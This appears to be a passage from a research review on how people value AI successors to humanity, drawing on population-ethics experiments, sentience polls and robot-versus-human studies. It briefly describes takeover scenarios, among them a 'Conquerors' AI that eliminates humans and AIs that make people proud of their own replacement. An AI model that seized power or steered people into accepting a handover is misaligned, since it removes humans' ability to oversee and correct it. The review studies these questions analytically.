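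People gave less weight to population size than the argument from astronomical futures requires. Participants compared pairs of happy civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, they preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (average 5.12) but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion (3.71). Their median ideal size was 1.5 million. The instructions ruled out overcrowding and resource shortages, but some participants mentioned such worries anyway.

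Participants cared more about how well each person lived than about how many people there were. They leaned towards a population of 1,000 people at the very top of a happiness scale over one of a billion people halfway between neutral and the top. When told to think carefully, they generally gave more weight to total happiness, but not enough to reverse this preference. The typical participant may therefore not see the loss of 10^58 future lives as anything like 10^50 times as bad as the loss of 10^8.

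When participants named the ideal size for a civilisation in which everyone is unhappy, their median answer was 100 people, not zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that some people may want humanity to continue for its own sake, even if people are miserable. But some participants may not have realised they could answer zero.

The questions were also difficult for participants, only 47% of whom recognised when two civilisations had the same total happiness. A second, anonymous evaluator quoted by Reinstein questioned whether the answers express moral intuitions or are close to random responses from people forced into a utilitarian framework. Random answers could not produce the consistent differences between conditions, so the results reflect something real, but the exact ratios are not very reliable. Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none. Lucius Caviola co-authored both sets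 of experiments and the 2026 surveys, so this evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers.

In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues also found that participants required a larger share of happy people before they would press a button to create a population than before they would call a population good. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* puts the average for the button at roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. The centre campaigns against suffering, and Caviola and colleagues' published paper confirms only that the ratio was higher. Even a modest difference would matter for AI, because anyone who builds a successor population is choosing to create it, not just judging whether it is good.

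### The thirty days after your death

Extinction might also damage lives that end before it happens. Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He expects that most would feel "profound dismay", partly for the people they love and partly because many of their own activities would begin to seem pointless. He thinks few would dismiss the disaster because they would not live to see it, or respond by adding up the joys and miseries it would prevent.

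Cancer research is Scheffler's main example. A cure may be decades away, and its value lies in helping many people over a long time, so the research would lose its point on both counts. Much political activism and institution-building would suffer in the same way, and people would probably be less willing to have children. He is less sure about art and scholarship, and thinks comfort and pleasure would be the least affected. Because people happily work on cancer research knowing they will die before it succeeds, Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own.

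One might object that people in this story give up on cancer research only because its goal is impossible to reach. Scheffler agrees, but finds it surprising that people so readily adopt goals that only others will live to see achieved. Other philosophers have replied that enough worthwhile projects would remain, or that people would come to value different things.

Scheffler admits that all of this is conjecture "of questionable reliability and in any case impossible to verify", and he uses "we" only for people who share his attitudes. There seems to be no published experiment that tests his claim. Researchers could randomly assign some participants to imagine a world without later generations and compare how worthwhile they and the other participants find their plans, but that would measure how people expect to feel, which is often a poor guide to how they do feel.

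The sterilisation version of Parfit's comparison offers some indirect evidence. If present lives lose much of their meaning when nobody comes after them, then sterilising everyone should harm people now alive in a way that sterilising 80% does not, which would be an extra reason to judge the final step greater. Yet 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans judged the first step greater. They may not expect the loss of meaning that Scheffler describes, or they may consider it smaller than the harm of mass infertility. It is also quite possible that they never thought of it during a short online survey.

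### What follows for a peaceful replacement

None of these researchers asked participants about AI successors, so any conclusion about a peaceful handover is an inference from their results. Such a handover would not kill or sterilise anyone, so it would avoid the harms that participants seem to have noticed most. Many people would probably find it far less bad than a massacre.

A handover with D at zero would be less bad, but people could still find it unacceptable. The remaining loss is the human future, minus whatever value a person sees in the successors. The British sterilisation result suggests that when nobody dies, close to half of people give that future more weight than the harm to the living. They would still object to the handover unless they thought AI lives could make up for human ones.

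The experiments on population ethics suggest that a modest population of very happy AIs could appeal to some people, provided they believed AIs can feel. Participants valued the creation of happy lives and cared more about the quality of those lives than their number. However, they judged only human lives. They also wanted happy lives to outnumber unhappy ones by a clear margin, which nobody can guarantee for AIs that do not yet exist.

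Scheffler's argument concerns the survival of other human beings, and his examples are also mixed on whether AI successors could take their place. AIs do not get cancer, so a cure would help no one after the last humans died, but a physicist or a novelist might still have an audience. Scheffler thinks people find comfort in a future whose inhabitants share their values and traditions, because it then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Whether AI successors would provide the same comfort probably depends on how much of human culture they keep.

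A direct test would only need to add one outcome to the utopia version: humans die out peacefully, and AIs enjoy the same wonderful future in their place. Participants who ranked this outcome close to the human utopia would mainly want good lives to continue. Telling half of the participants that the AIs are certainly sentient would help show how much a low ranking was due to doubt that AIs can feel.

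## Surveys on futures run or inhabited by AI

An online survey came close to that direct test, although its respondents were not representative of the public. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) reports on the first 14,866 people to answer questions accompanying *Life 3.0*, his book about the future of AI. He asked whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of 12 futures they preferred, including one in which AIs replace humans with the humans' approval.

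No known representative survey asks people to choose directly between human and AI successors. Pollsters have asked whether anyone should build very advanced or sentient AI, what rights it should have and how likely it is to feel anything, but the answers bear only indirectly on succession.

### Twelve futures

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve options. Humans survive in nine of them, though they are not happy in all of them. In the other three, humans do not survive. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans "but give us a graceful exit", and people come to see them as parents see a child who is cleverer than they are. In "Conquerors", an AI decides that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources and gets rid of them. In "Self-destruction", humanity dies out by other means, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, before anyone builds a superintelligence.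 These three roughly match the peaceful handover, the violent takeover and the asteroid in the earlier comparison.

A person's favourite from this list is weak evidence of how she regards AI heirs. She might be content with "Descendants" and still prefer "Libertarian Utopia", where humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live together in peace, because nobody is replaced. Asking respondents to compare the options in pairs would be more informative.

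| Descendants compared with | What the choice would show |
|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Whether AI heirs are better than no heirs |
| Conquerors | How much it matters that the exit is peaceful |
| Reversion (humans go back to life before modern technology) | What people would give up so that humans continue |
| Libertarian Utopia | Whether people want AIs to replace humans or only to live beside them |

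The description of Descendants also builds in a favorable judgment by stipulating that people will be proud of their replacements. Someone who likes this option may only be agreeing that it would be good if everyone were happy with the ending. The AIs lead people to feel this pride, which raises the same doubt about consent as Torres's persuasive superintelligence.

Tegmark's respondents chose to take the survey after finding it through his book or on the website of a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, so they were probably far more interested in the subject than most people. The large sample doesn't correct for this. In a random sample of the same size (14,866 people), chance would typically shift the percentages by less than one point. But if 10% of the public liked the idea of AI heirs, and these people were three times as likely as everyone else to take such a survey, they would make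 up 25% of the respondents, however many people were recruited this way. The survey also began five years before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had ever talked to a capable AI.

### Support for bans and for rights

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey has better samples, but its questions are less direct. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports its first three waves, each with a nationally representative sample of American adults. The researchers surveyed 1,232 people in late 2021, asked 1,169 others the same questions in spring 2023, and asked another 1,099 a different set in mid-2023.

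In 2023, 69% of respondents supported banning sentient AI and 63% supported banning AI smarter than humans. Opposition to building such systems had grown since 2021, but support for giving sentient AI legal rights had hardly changed. In 2021, 37.2% agreed with the statement "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs", and in 2023, 38% supported such rights.

The shares of respondents who supported a ban on sentient AI and who supported legal rights for it add up to 107%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 7% supported both. These views are consistent, just as someone can want breeders to stop producing dogs that struggle to breathe and also want the law to protect the ones already born.

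A later survey found much less support for a ban. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a representative sample of 825 American adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). They asked about AI with "subjective experience", defined as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceptions as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban such systems and 41% disagreed. Among the researchers, 66% disagreed.

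Part of the gap between 69% and 31% may come from the answer options. Dreksler and colleagues let people choose a neutral midpoint or "I don't know", and 28% of the public took neither side. But even if all of them had favoured the ban, support would have reached only 59%. The wording probably matters too, because "sentient AI" calls to mind robots from films and "subjective experience" sounds like a philosophical term. Opinion may also have changed in the year between the surveys, though AIMS had found support for a ban rising. Whatever explains the gap, the 69% is not a firm measure of how many Americans oppose sentient AI.

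The public was stricter with developers than with governments. 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, and 31% disagreed. The AI researchers, who are the people most likely to build such systems, were much more comfortable with them. 17% agreed with the statement, and 59% disagreed.

Both groups strongly agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have responsibilities, such as being honest and answering for its actions. They leaned towards giving it basic protections, including respect, protection under the law and the kind of care people give their pets. They were least willing to grant it autonomy, civil and political rights such as citizenship and voting, or "computing rights" such as access to energy and the freedom to develop itself. AI successors would have all of these and more, so someone who wants AIs treated kindly may still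 not want them in charge.

Respondents also supported protecting the welfare of such AIs far less than protecting animals or the environment, and their support was closer to that for protecting businesses. The question was about AIs that do have subjective experience, so doubt about their feelings should not have mattered, and the result may point to a substrate preference. But respondents may have doubted that the AIs could feel anyway, or thought that a powerful machine needs less protection than an animal does. Experiments that vary whether an artificial being can feel are a better test of this preference.

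*World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) analysed 2,401 AIMS participants' predictions about how people would treat AIs in a world where sentient AI is common. Participants predicted whether people would exploit AIs' labour, treat them cruelly or use them as research subjects, and whether AI welfare, campaigns for AI rights and reducing the number of unhappy AIs would be important. Expectations were mixed on average. Participants' politics and how much mind they saw in AI each predicted their answers to all six questions. All six questions concern a future in which humans still exist and have power over AIs, rather than one in which AIs have replaced them.

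### Opposing AI is not the same as preferring human heirs

The Future of Life Institute, which hosted Tegmark's survey, more recently polled 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Only 5% wanted developers to build expert-level or superhuman AI as quickly as possible, while 64% said that developers should either wait to build superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or never build it. For expert-level AI, 57% gave one of these two answers (40% wanted to wait and 17% never wanted it built).

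The Future of Life Institute had a stake in the result. It released the poll alongside an open letter, with more than 1,000 signatories, that called for a moratorium on superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Its announcement quoted its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who accused companies of racing towards "smarter-than-human AI that is designed to replace people". Still, AIMS had found 63% support for an outright ban two years earlier, so a majority for caution is not surprising.

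Participants also rated reasons against developing advanced AI. The reasons they supported most concerned human extinction or enfeeblement and the concentration of power. The institute's summary puts "replacement" beside extinction in its heading, but this isn't clear evidence that people reject AI successors. Machines could replace people in their jobs, in making decisions or as inhabitants of the planet, and only the last two amount to succession. Opposition to AI that only matches human experts, which isn't an obvious successor to humanity, was just seven points lower than opposition to superhuman AI. Much of the opposition is therefore probably about more immediate concerns than succession.

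The 40% who would accept expert-level AI once it is safe and controllable are also hard to classify. A controllable AI works for humans and does not succeed them. These respondents may set that condition because they think humans must stay in charge for good, or only because they want to be sure that nobody gets hurt.

Even a person with no preference for human heirs can have good reason to oppose building advanced AI. Suppose building it has a chance q of ending in a violent takeover, and otherwise brings benefits worth B. As before, D stands for the deaths of everyone alive, H for the lost human future and pA for the discounted value of the AI civilisation. She should oppose building it if q(D + H − pA) > (1 − q)B. If she values the AI civilisation exactly as highly as the human one, H − pA is zero and the condition becomes qD > (1 − q)B. With a 5% chance of takeover, she should then oppose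 it if killing everyone is more than 19 times as bad as the benefits are good. She could therefore support a ban solely because she wants to protect people now alive.

Some supporters of a ban on sentient AI may want it for the AIs' own sake. If they expect people to exploit or mistreat such beings, they may prefer that none exist, much as a couple might decide against having children in a war zone without thinking those children would matter less than others.

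Poll questions also leave out the comparison most relevant to succession, between AI heirs and an empty planet. Respondents instead weigh building AI against the status quo, in which humans continue. Someone who ranks human continuation first, AI heirs second and an empty planet last could therefore oppose advanced AI in every poll. These surveys don't rule out that most people hold this ranking.

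Enthusiasm for AI isn't a good guide to whether people would accept AI successors either. Participants in the 2025 poll who saw reasons to develop AI mostly pointed to solving scientific and social problems and creating abundance, presumably for people. Much the same seems to hold for experts who play down the danger. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about what will happen and why. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. However, speakers left 42.5% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. Guests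 who would be content with AI successors might also have preferred not to say so.

### Whether AI successors would feel anything

The extent to which AI successors could make up for the loss of a human future depends partly on p, the chance that they are sentient. Dreksler and colleagues asked for the probability that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts on similar questions in early 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and people who study digital minds (computer systems capable of subjective experience). The table gives the median answers.

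| Chance that such AI exists | AI researchers | US public | 67 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2024 (experts: by 2025) | 1% | 5% | 4.5% |
| By 2030 | – | – | 20% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% | – |
| By 2050 | – | – | 50% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Judging by their median answers, all three groups consider it unlikely that such AI already exists and more likely than not that it will by the end of the century. Individual answers varied widely, though. The public's answers for 2100 had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, about what one would expect if many people answered near 0% and many others near 100%. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%, compared with 10% among the researchers.

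These results fit earlier ones. Dreksler and colleagues cite several surveys, including a 2021 survey by Martínez and Winter, in which people doubted that current AI had subjective experience but did not rule it out for the future. In the AIMS survey, one in five American adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient. A minority of that size could explain why the public's mean estimate for 2024 was 16% when the median was 5%.

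The 67 experts answered a stricter question. Caviola and Saad told them to count only digital minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, which should lower their estimates. But the definition included brain simulations, and the researchers recruited many participants through groups that study digital minds, whose members are more likely to take the idea seriously. These differences may partly cancel out, so the close agreement between the columns could be a coincidence.

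The public's 60% is an estimate of the chance that some AI will have subjective experience by 2100, which may differ from p. If p were 60%, a person who otherwise valued the two civilisations equally would lose 40% of H if AI successors took the place of humans. But p could be lower, because a world with a few machines that feel could be run by millions that don't. It could also be higher, because the 60% allows for the chance that nobody ever builds very advanced AI, which AI successors would have to be. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge or to write complex books. Someone who believes that will probably find it hard to imagine a machine running a civilisation without feeling anything. Most of the AI researchers did not think any of the listed abilities required subjective experience, so they could give the same forecast for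 2100 and still doubt that capable successors would feel.

People might never be sure whether AI successors can feel. Both the public and the researchers gave a median 60% chance that we could tell whether an AI has subjective experience. The median confidence they would need before giving an AI at least some moral consideration was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers. People who need that much confidence would presumably need more before accepting an AI as humanity's heir.

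Belief in AI sentience could also make succession less attractive. In the public sample, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Convincing people that machines can feel might therefore raise the value they see in an AI civilisation but also make them more afraid of how it would begin. Asking only whether they support sentient AI would not separate these effects.

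The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad disagreed on whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, though they leaned slightly towards positive. Some expected developers to design digital minds for well-being, or digital minds to modify themselves to feel better. Others feared mistreatment, suffering during training, or designers who gave no thought to welfare. The experts also expected the number of digital minds to grow fast. Assuming that the first digital mind appears by 2040 and comes from machine learning, their median estimate was that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Such rapid growth would make it matter much more whether most digital minds were happy or miserable.

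### What AI safety leaders count as a loss

Some people who work to prevent AI catastrophes do not insist that humans must continue. In February 2026, ahead of a summit they were to attend, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the average was 34%. Some respondents noted what they had included in or excluded from their estimates.

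One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another also excluded futures in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values, even if the successors are AIs that make the decisions. A third thought extinction was less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said need not make the future bad.

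The first two seem to care mainly about the survival of human values, and less about that of the species. Both are close to the view of the researcher at the New York symposium who did not mind if no humans survived, except that the second wants people to choose the handover deliberately. The third leaves open what would make the future good.

We cannot infer from these remarks how common such views are in the field, because the organisers published only a selection of comments and did not ask everyone about successors. Critics also pointed out that the summit drew heavily on people who already shared an outlook, and the published results cover only those who agreed to make their answers public.

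The remarks make the 25% harder to interpret. Respondents who expected the same futures could give different numbers, depending on whether they counted a willing handover as disempowerment. Someone who saw a 15% chance of violent takeover and a 20% chance of a willing handover to AIs with human values could answer 15% or 35%.

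## Experiments that weigh humans against artificial beings

Dreksler and colleagues' survey did not establish whether Americans were less willing to protect AI than animals because AI is artificial or because they doubted that it could feel. The answer matters to the charge that people who fear an AI takeover are merely attached to their own species, because that charge would be wrong about anyone who would stop preferring humans once she was sure that AIs feel.

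A person's concern for an artificial being, compared with her concern for a human, is roughly s × w. Here s is how far she believes the being can feel what a human feels, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), and w is the weight she would give it, compared with a human, if she were sure it could. Doubt about sentience lowers s, and substrate preference lowers w. Someone with s = 0.5 and w = 1 and someone with s = 1 and w = 0.5 both have half as much concern for the machine as for a human. Proof that machines feel what humans feel would double the first person's concern but wouldn't change the second's.

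To separate the two, researchers can describe two beings with identical mental capacities, one biological and one artificial, and ask how wrong it would be to harm each, or which one to save. If participants still favour the biological being, w is probably below 1. The test works only if participants accept the description, so researchers also have to ask participants what they believe about the beings' minds. The answers must also express moral concern rather than liking or comfort.

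### Robots that pass for human

*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments on imagined robots that nobody could tell from a person. In Study 3, all 201 participants saw a picture of a woman who supposedly worked in a health shop. The researchers told one group that she was human and the other that she was a robot from the near future, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". Such robots would pass as human in long conversations and do anything that human employees can do.

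The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column is the gap between the average ratings for the human and the humanlike robot, divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 is a medium-sized difference, and 2 is a very large one.

| Study | What participants rated | Human | Humanlike robot | Today's robots | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comfort with meeting it | 7.01 | 5.67 | 4.30 | 0.54 |
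| 2 | Comfort with shopping where it works | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 | 1.52 |
| 2 | Consciousness and a soul | 8.60 | 1.68 | 0.90 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Its shop and its service | 6.83 | 5.27 | – | 0.69 |
| 3 | Consciousness, soul, empathy and experience of meaning | 7.01 | 1.72 | – | 2.17 |
| 5 | Its shop and its service | 6.44 | 5.67 | – | 0.30 |

Participants saw the same pictures whether they read about a human or a humanlike robot, so looks can't explain these gaps. De Freitas and colleagues argue that people like the robot less because they don't see it as a living organism and so conclude that it lacks consciousness and a soul. In preliminary interviews, most participants preferred humans to perfect robot copies. Many eventually said that being a living organism has value in itself, which is a clear statement of substrate preference, but others gave reasons related to consciousness and empathy.

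The ratings are a poor test of substrate preference. A customer may dislike buying medicine from a robot and still think it wrong to hurt one. Participants also didn't accept that the robot's mind was equal to a human's, since they rated its inner life 1.72 out of 10 and the woman's 7.01. The researchers treat this as a refusal to draw the rational conclusion. But the description was mostly about what the robots could do, and philosophers still dispute whether anything that behaves like a human must also feel as a human does. Participants who denied that the robot was conscious were taking a side in that dispute, and they weren't obviously wrong.

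In Study 3, the human's advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for how biological and how conscious each being seemed. This is weak evidence that people object to robots only because they doubt that robots have minds. The ratings of the human and the robot were so far apart that the analysis could hardly separate the effect of being a robot from the effect of seeming to have no mind. In Study 2, perceived inner life correlated with comfort at 0.63 across all participants, but at only 0.18 among those who saw robots.

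To change people's belief in robot minds, Study 4 had 200 people watch a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not, and then write down why the argument was probably true. Belief in robot minds averaged 6.36 in the first group and 3.02 in the second. The first group was also more comfortable with a shop staffed by robots (5.11 compared with 3.88), more interested in a robot companion (3.50 compared with 1.87), and felt more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines. Belief in machine minds makes people warmer towards robots, but the study didn't compare robots with humans, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two this belief would close.

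Two days before Study 5, participants rated statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". The 65% who scored above 4.4 out of 10 on this scale rated the humanlike robot's service 1.27 points below the human's, while the rest did not rate the two significantly differently. The majority's high scores could reflect a substrate preference or simply a belief that robots feel nothing. Someone with that belief would also agree that robots count for less and that people may trade them like possessions.

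### When denying a mind is convenient

Only Study 6 measured moral concern, and it compared robots with other robots. Its 519 participants read about robots physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group read nothing more, another learned that the robots' parts wear out until they die, and a third learned that people send them into radioactive mines, where radiation kills them early. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that it would be wrong to harm the robots, exploit them, let them die or override their will.

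Moral concern averaged 51 with no further information, 49 for the robots that wore out and 35 for the miners. Participants also thought the miners less able to understand that they were being harmed, at 40 compared with 47 and 49 in the other two conditions, though the miners were not described as having simpler minds. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the way people give an animal less credit for a mind when they regard it as food, which makes eating it easier to justify.

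In the statistical analysis, the belief that the miners understood less accounts for about 4 of the 16 points of lost concern. The rest may be because participants thought it acceptable to send robots to their deaths in place of people, even robots that understand what is happening to them.

This complicates the division between s and w. If people attribute less of a mind to a being when they want to use it, some of their doubt about its sentience results from how they value the being, and evidence will not easily change that doubt. People who strongly want humans to stay in charge might likewise find reasons to doubt that any successor feels, though nobody seems to have tested this.

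### How much of a mind people will grant

In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola described a study of what it takes for people to believe an AI has feelings. He and Ali Ladak asked more than 1,000 Americans to imagine a colleague in the year 2100 called Emma, who is warm and a little shy on a video call and turns out to be an AI. Participants rated the extent to which she had real feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. They placed her just above ChatGPT, which they rated at around 10. They rated an ant at around 45, humans close to 100 and chimpanzees slightly below humans.

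Other groups read versions that gave progressively more reasons to believe Emma was conscious. In the first of these, all the experts agreed that she was. The next added that participants had known her for a year and grown close to her, and the one after that also made her an exact digital copy of a human brain. Even in that version, her average was slightly below the ant's. Adding a lifelike body made the two averages equal. In the last version, Emma was a human childhood friend whose surgeons had replaced her neurons one at a time with chips while she reported feeling no different. Her average was then higher than the ant's, but still closer to it than to the chimpanzee's.

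These are averages, and Caviola stressed that individual answers differed enormously. But if expert consensus and a neuron-by-neuron copy don't persuade the typical participant, one sentence saying that a robot is "mentally indistinguishable" from us probably won't either. Participants in such experiments can therefore read that the two minds are equivalent and still believe they differ. Those beliefs could shift quickly once people live with such machines.

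### Four rounds with a chatbot

Another online study measured both belief and moral concern. In it, 400 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender and politics, answered questions about chimpanzees and "digital humans". Participants read that digital humans were complete computer simulations of people, including their bodies and brains, and would therefore have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans.

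Participants rated a chimpanzee and a digital human from 0 to 100 on intelligence, capacity to suffer, and how bad it would be to harm them, with 100 meaning equal to a typical human. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to discuss one of the two beings with GPT-4o for four rounds. GPT-4o had instructions to persuade them that harming that being would be as wrong as harming an ordinary person. Afterwards, participants saw their earlier answers and could change them. The table shows each being's ratings from the participants who discussed it, and the effect of the conversation in standard deviations.

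| | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital human: badness of harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| Digital human: capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| Digital human: intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 0.30 |
| Chimpanzee: badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| Chimpanzee: capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Chimpanzee: intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 0.37 |

The ratings from before the conversation are more informative. Participants thought digital humans were much more intelligent than chimpanzees but far less able to suffer, and they cared much more about the chimpanzees. Across all the answers, each extra point for capacity to suffer was associated with a 0.65-point increase in how bad participants thought harm would be, compared with 0.12 points for each extra point for intelligence.

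These averages give a rough estimate of s and w. Harming a digital human scored 55.6 points below harming a biological one. If concern followed only the perceived capacity to suffer, it would have scored 46.3 points below, which leaves 9.3 points for everything else, including substrate preference. This puts s at about 0.54 and w at about 0.83, so doubt about sentience accounts for most of the gap. For chimpanzees, w is about 0.96. Dividing one average by another is crude, and if people deny minds when it suits them, the figure for s partly reflects preference. But the researchers also tentatively concluded that low concern for digital humans is mainly due to scepticism about their sentience.

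It is less clear how much of the 12.5-point rise in concern for digital humans came from reduced doubt. The published analysis attributes 0.6 points to reduced doubt for digital humans and 5.9 points for chimpanzees. These two figures appear to be swapped, because the chimpanzee ratings rose by only 3.7 points in total and belief in chimpanzees' capacity to suffer hardly changed. If so, reduced doubt accounts for nearly half of the rise for digital humans.

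Politeness probably explains some of that rise. After a chatbot has argued for a position for four rounds, anyone who is shown their earlier answer and invited to change it can guess what the researchers hope for. The researchers tried to correct for this by using each group as a control for the other, but people who had just discussed chimpanzees felt no pressure to change their minds about digital humans. The researchers also planned to question everyone again about a month later but do not seem to have published the result, so the change may not have lasted beyond the survey.

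Other experiments also suggest that people give a being more moral weight if they believe it can feel, but that this belief is not the only factor. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 participants, in which describing an AI as sentient raised moral consideration for it more than describing it as autonomous did. In three experiments with 652 adults, beliefs about consciousness partly explained why people give more moral weight to beings biologically similar to us.

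People may also care more about AIs that resemble humans. When 1,163 participants judged AIs that differed in 11 features, a humanlike body and prosocial behaviour, such as cooperating and recognising emotions, most increased how wrong it seemed to harm them. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites earlier work in which digital human brains and humanlike robots received the most concern of any artificial beings. People may infer feelings from a humanlike body, even though it doesn't prove there is a mind, or they may care about whatever looks like them.

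### Giving up five cents

What people do to an AI can differ from what they say about it. Carter Allen, Joshua Lewis and Caviola designed a game in which participants interacted with a version of ChatGPT that claimed it could suffer. In each of three rounds, they could earn a small bonus by pressing a button to "harm" the AI, which then produced vivid descriptions of pain and pleas to stop. If they declined the bonus, it thanked them. *Reluctance to Harm AI* (2025) reports that 394 participants pressed the button in an average of 1.8 of the three rounds. In a newer version, *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans pressed it in an average of 1.4 rounds. Most participants in the original study did not believe the AI could suffer, and those in the newer one were generally sceptical too.

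The bonus was five cents a round, so people in the newer version gave up about eight cents on average to avoid hurting something they thought felt little or nothing. Participants harmed the AI more often when the researchers raised the stakes.

The researchers told another group that the AI's replies had been written before the study began, so pressing the button only revealed existing text. Those participants were quite willing to press it, which suggests that the others weren't reluctant just because they disliked reading pleas for mercy. Caviola concludes that people hold back when they sense "someone" there who responds to them, even if they don't think that someone is conscious. Participants' own explanations fit this. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), many called harming the AI "just wrong" or a sign of bad character.

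The control group doesn't rule out a more ordinary explanation. The researchers had told participants that, according to experts, nobody could exclude the possibility of the AI suffering. Someone who puts that chance at one in a thousand, and who would pay more than $50 to spare another being real agony, should refuse the five cents. She has no reason to refuse in the control group, where the text already exists and pressing the button can't hurt anyone. Someone who rates the AI's capacity to suffer near zero could still believe there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it suffers.

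Either way, the result does not contradict the low concern people express in surveys. People can give up a few cents and still rank AI welfare below animal welfare, and they can want to be decent while thinking that an AI has no claims at all. The game is therefore weak evidence about how people value AI successors, because most people who would refuse to mistreat a robot do not want to leave the world to robots.

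### The human or the chimpanzee

People also favour humans over other animals, even though both are biological. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with human answers from earlier studies. In one of those studies, 296 American adults imagined a human and a chimpanzee dying of the same disease, with medicine for only one. Participants were told that both could suffer equally. In some versions the two also had identical cognitive capacities, and in another the chimpanzee's were higher. On average, participants favoured the human in every version. When choosing between two humans, they only weakly favoured the one with higher cognitive capacities.

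Another set of dilemmas involved two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs, in numbers from one to a hundred. The bias towards humans was much weaker among 249 children aged five to nine than among 224 adults. That suggests people learn part of this bias as they grow up, so it could change.

Participants may have had reasons other than prejudice for saving the human. She probably has more years left to live, people may depend on her, and participants may have doubted that the chimpanzee was her equal, just as they doubted that the robots were. But the dilemmas expose a gap in the robot experiments, because a robot differs from a person both in its material and in not belonging to our species. Even if participants had fully accepted that its mind was equal, they could have preferred the human out of loyalty to our species rather than any objection to silicon.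 To separate these motives, an experiment would need a third option, such as an intelligent alien made of flesh. People who cared only about the material would treat the alien like a human, while people loyal to the species would treat it like the robot.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Participants in the chatbot study rated harming a chimpanzee about 84% as bad as harming a human, yet people who can save only one of the two save the human. The estimate of 0.83 for w came from the same kind of rating, so a forced choice between a human and a digital human might reveal a much stronger preference for the human.

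### From one being to a civilisation

None of these studies asked people to trade human lives against artificial ones or to choose between whole populations. If people valued a civilisation by adding up what they feel for each member, the ratings from before the chatbot conversation would make a civilisation of digital humans worth 44% as much as an equally large and happy human one. A digital civilisation a little over twice as large would be worth the same as the human one. If machines multiplied quickly, as they might, people who valued civilisations this way would soon have to prefer the machines.

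Most people probably don't reason like this. In Caviola and colleagues' experiments on population ethics, participants gave more weight to how well each person lived than to how many people there were, so doubling the number of digital humans might not make up for valuing each one less. The ratings also measure how wrong people think it is to harm a being that exists, but most of humanity's possible successors don't exist yet, and never creating them wouldn't harm them.

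Someone who would save a human before a robot in an emergency doesn't necessarily want humanity's successors to be human. A firefighter who would always carry out the person first is refusing to let somebody die. A peaceful handover wouldn't leave anyone to die, so she could be content for robots to take over.

Someone can also value every robot as highly as every person and still want humans to continue. In the same way, a person can believe that speakers of English and Cornish matter equally and still be sorry to see Cornish die out. She wants to keep a language and a way of life, and would not be reassured that the same number of equally happy people will speak something else. Even a perfect experiment on individuals, in which every participant accepted that the humans and robots had equal minds, would find no bias in someone who wants humanity to continue for this kind of reason.

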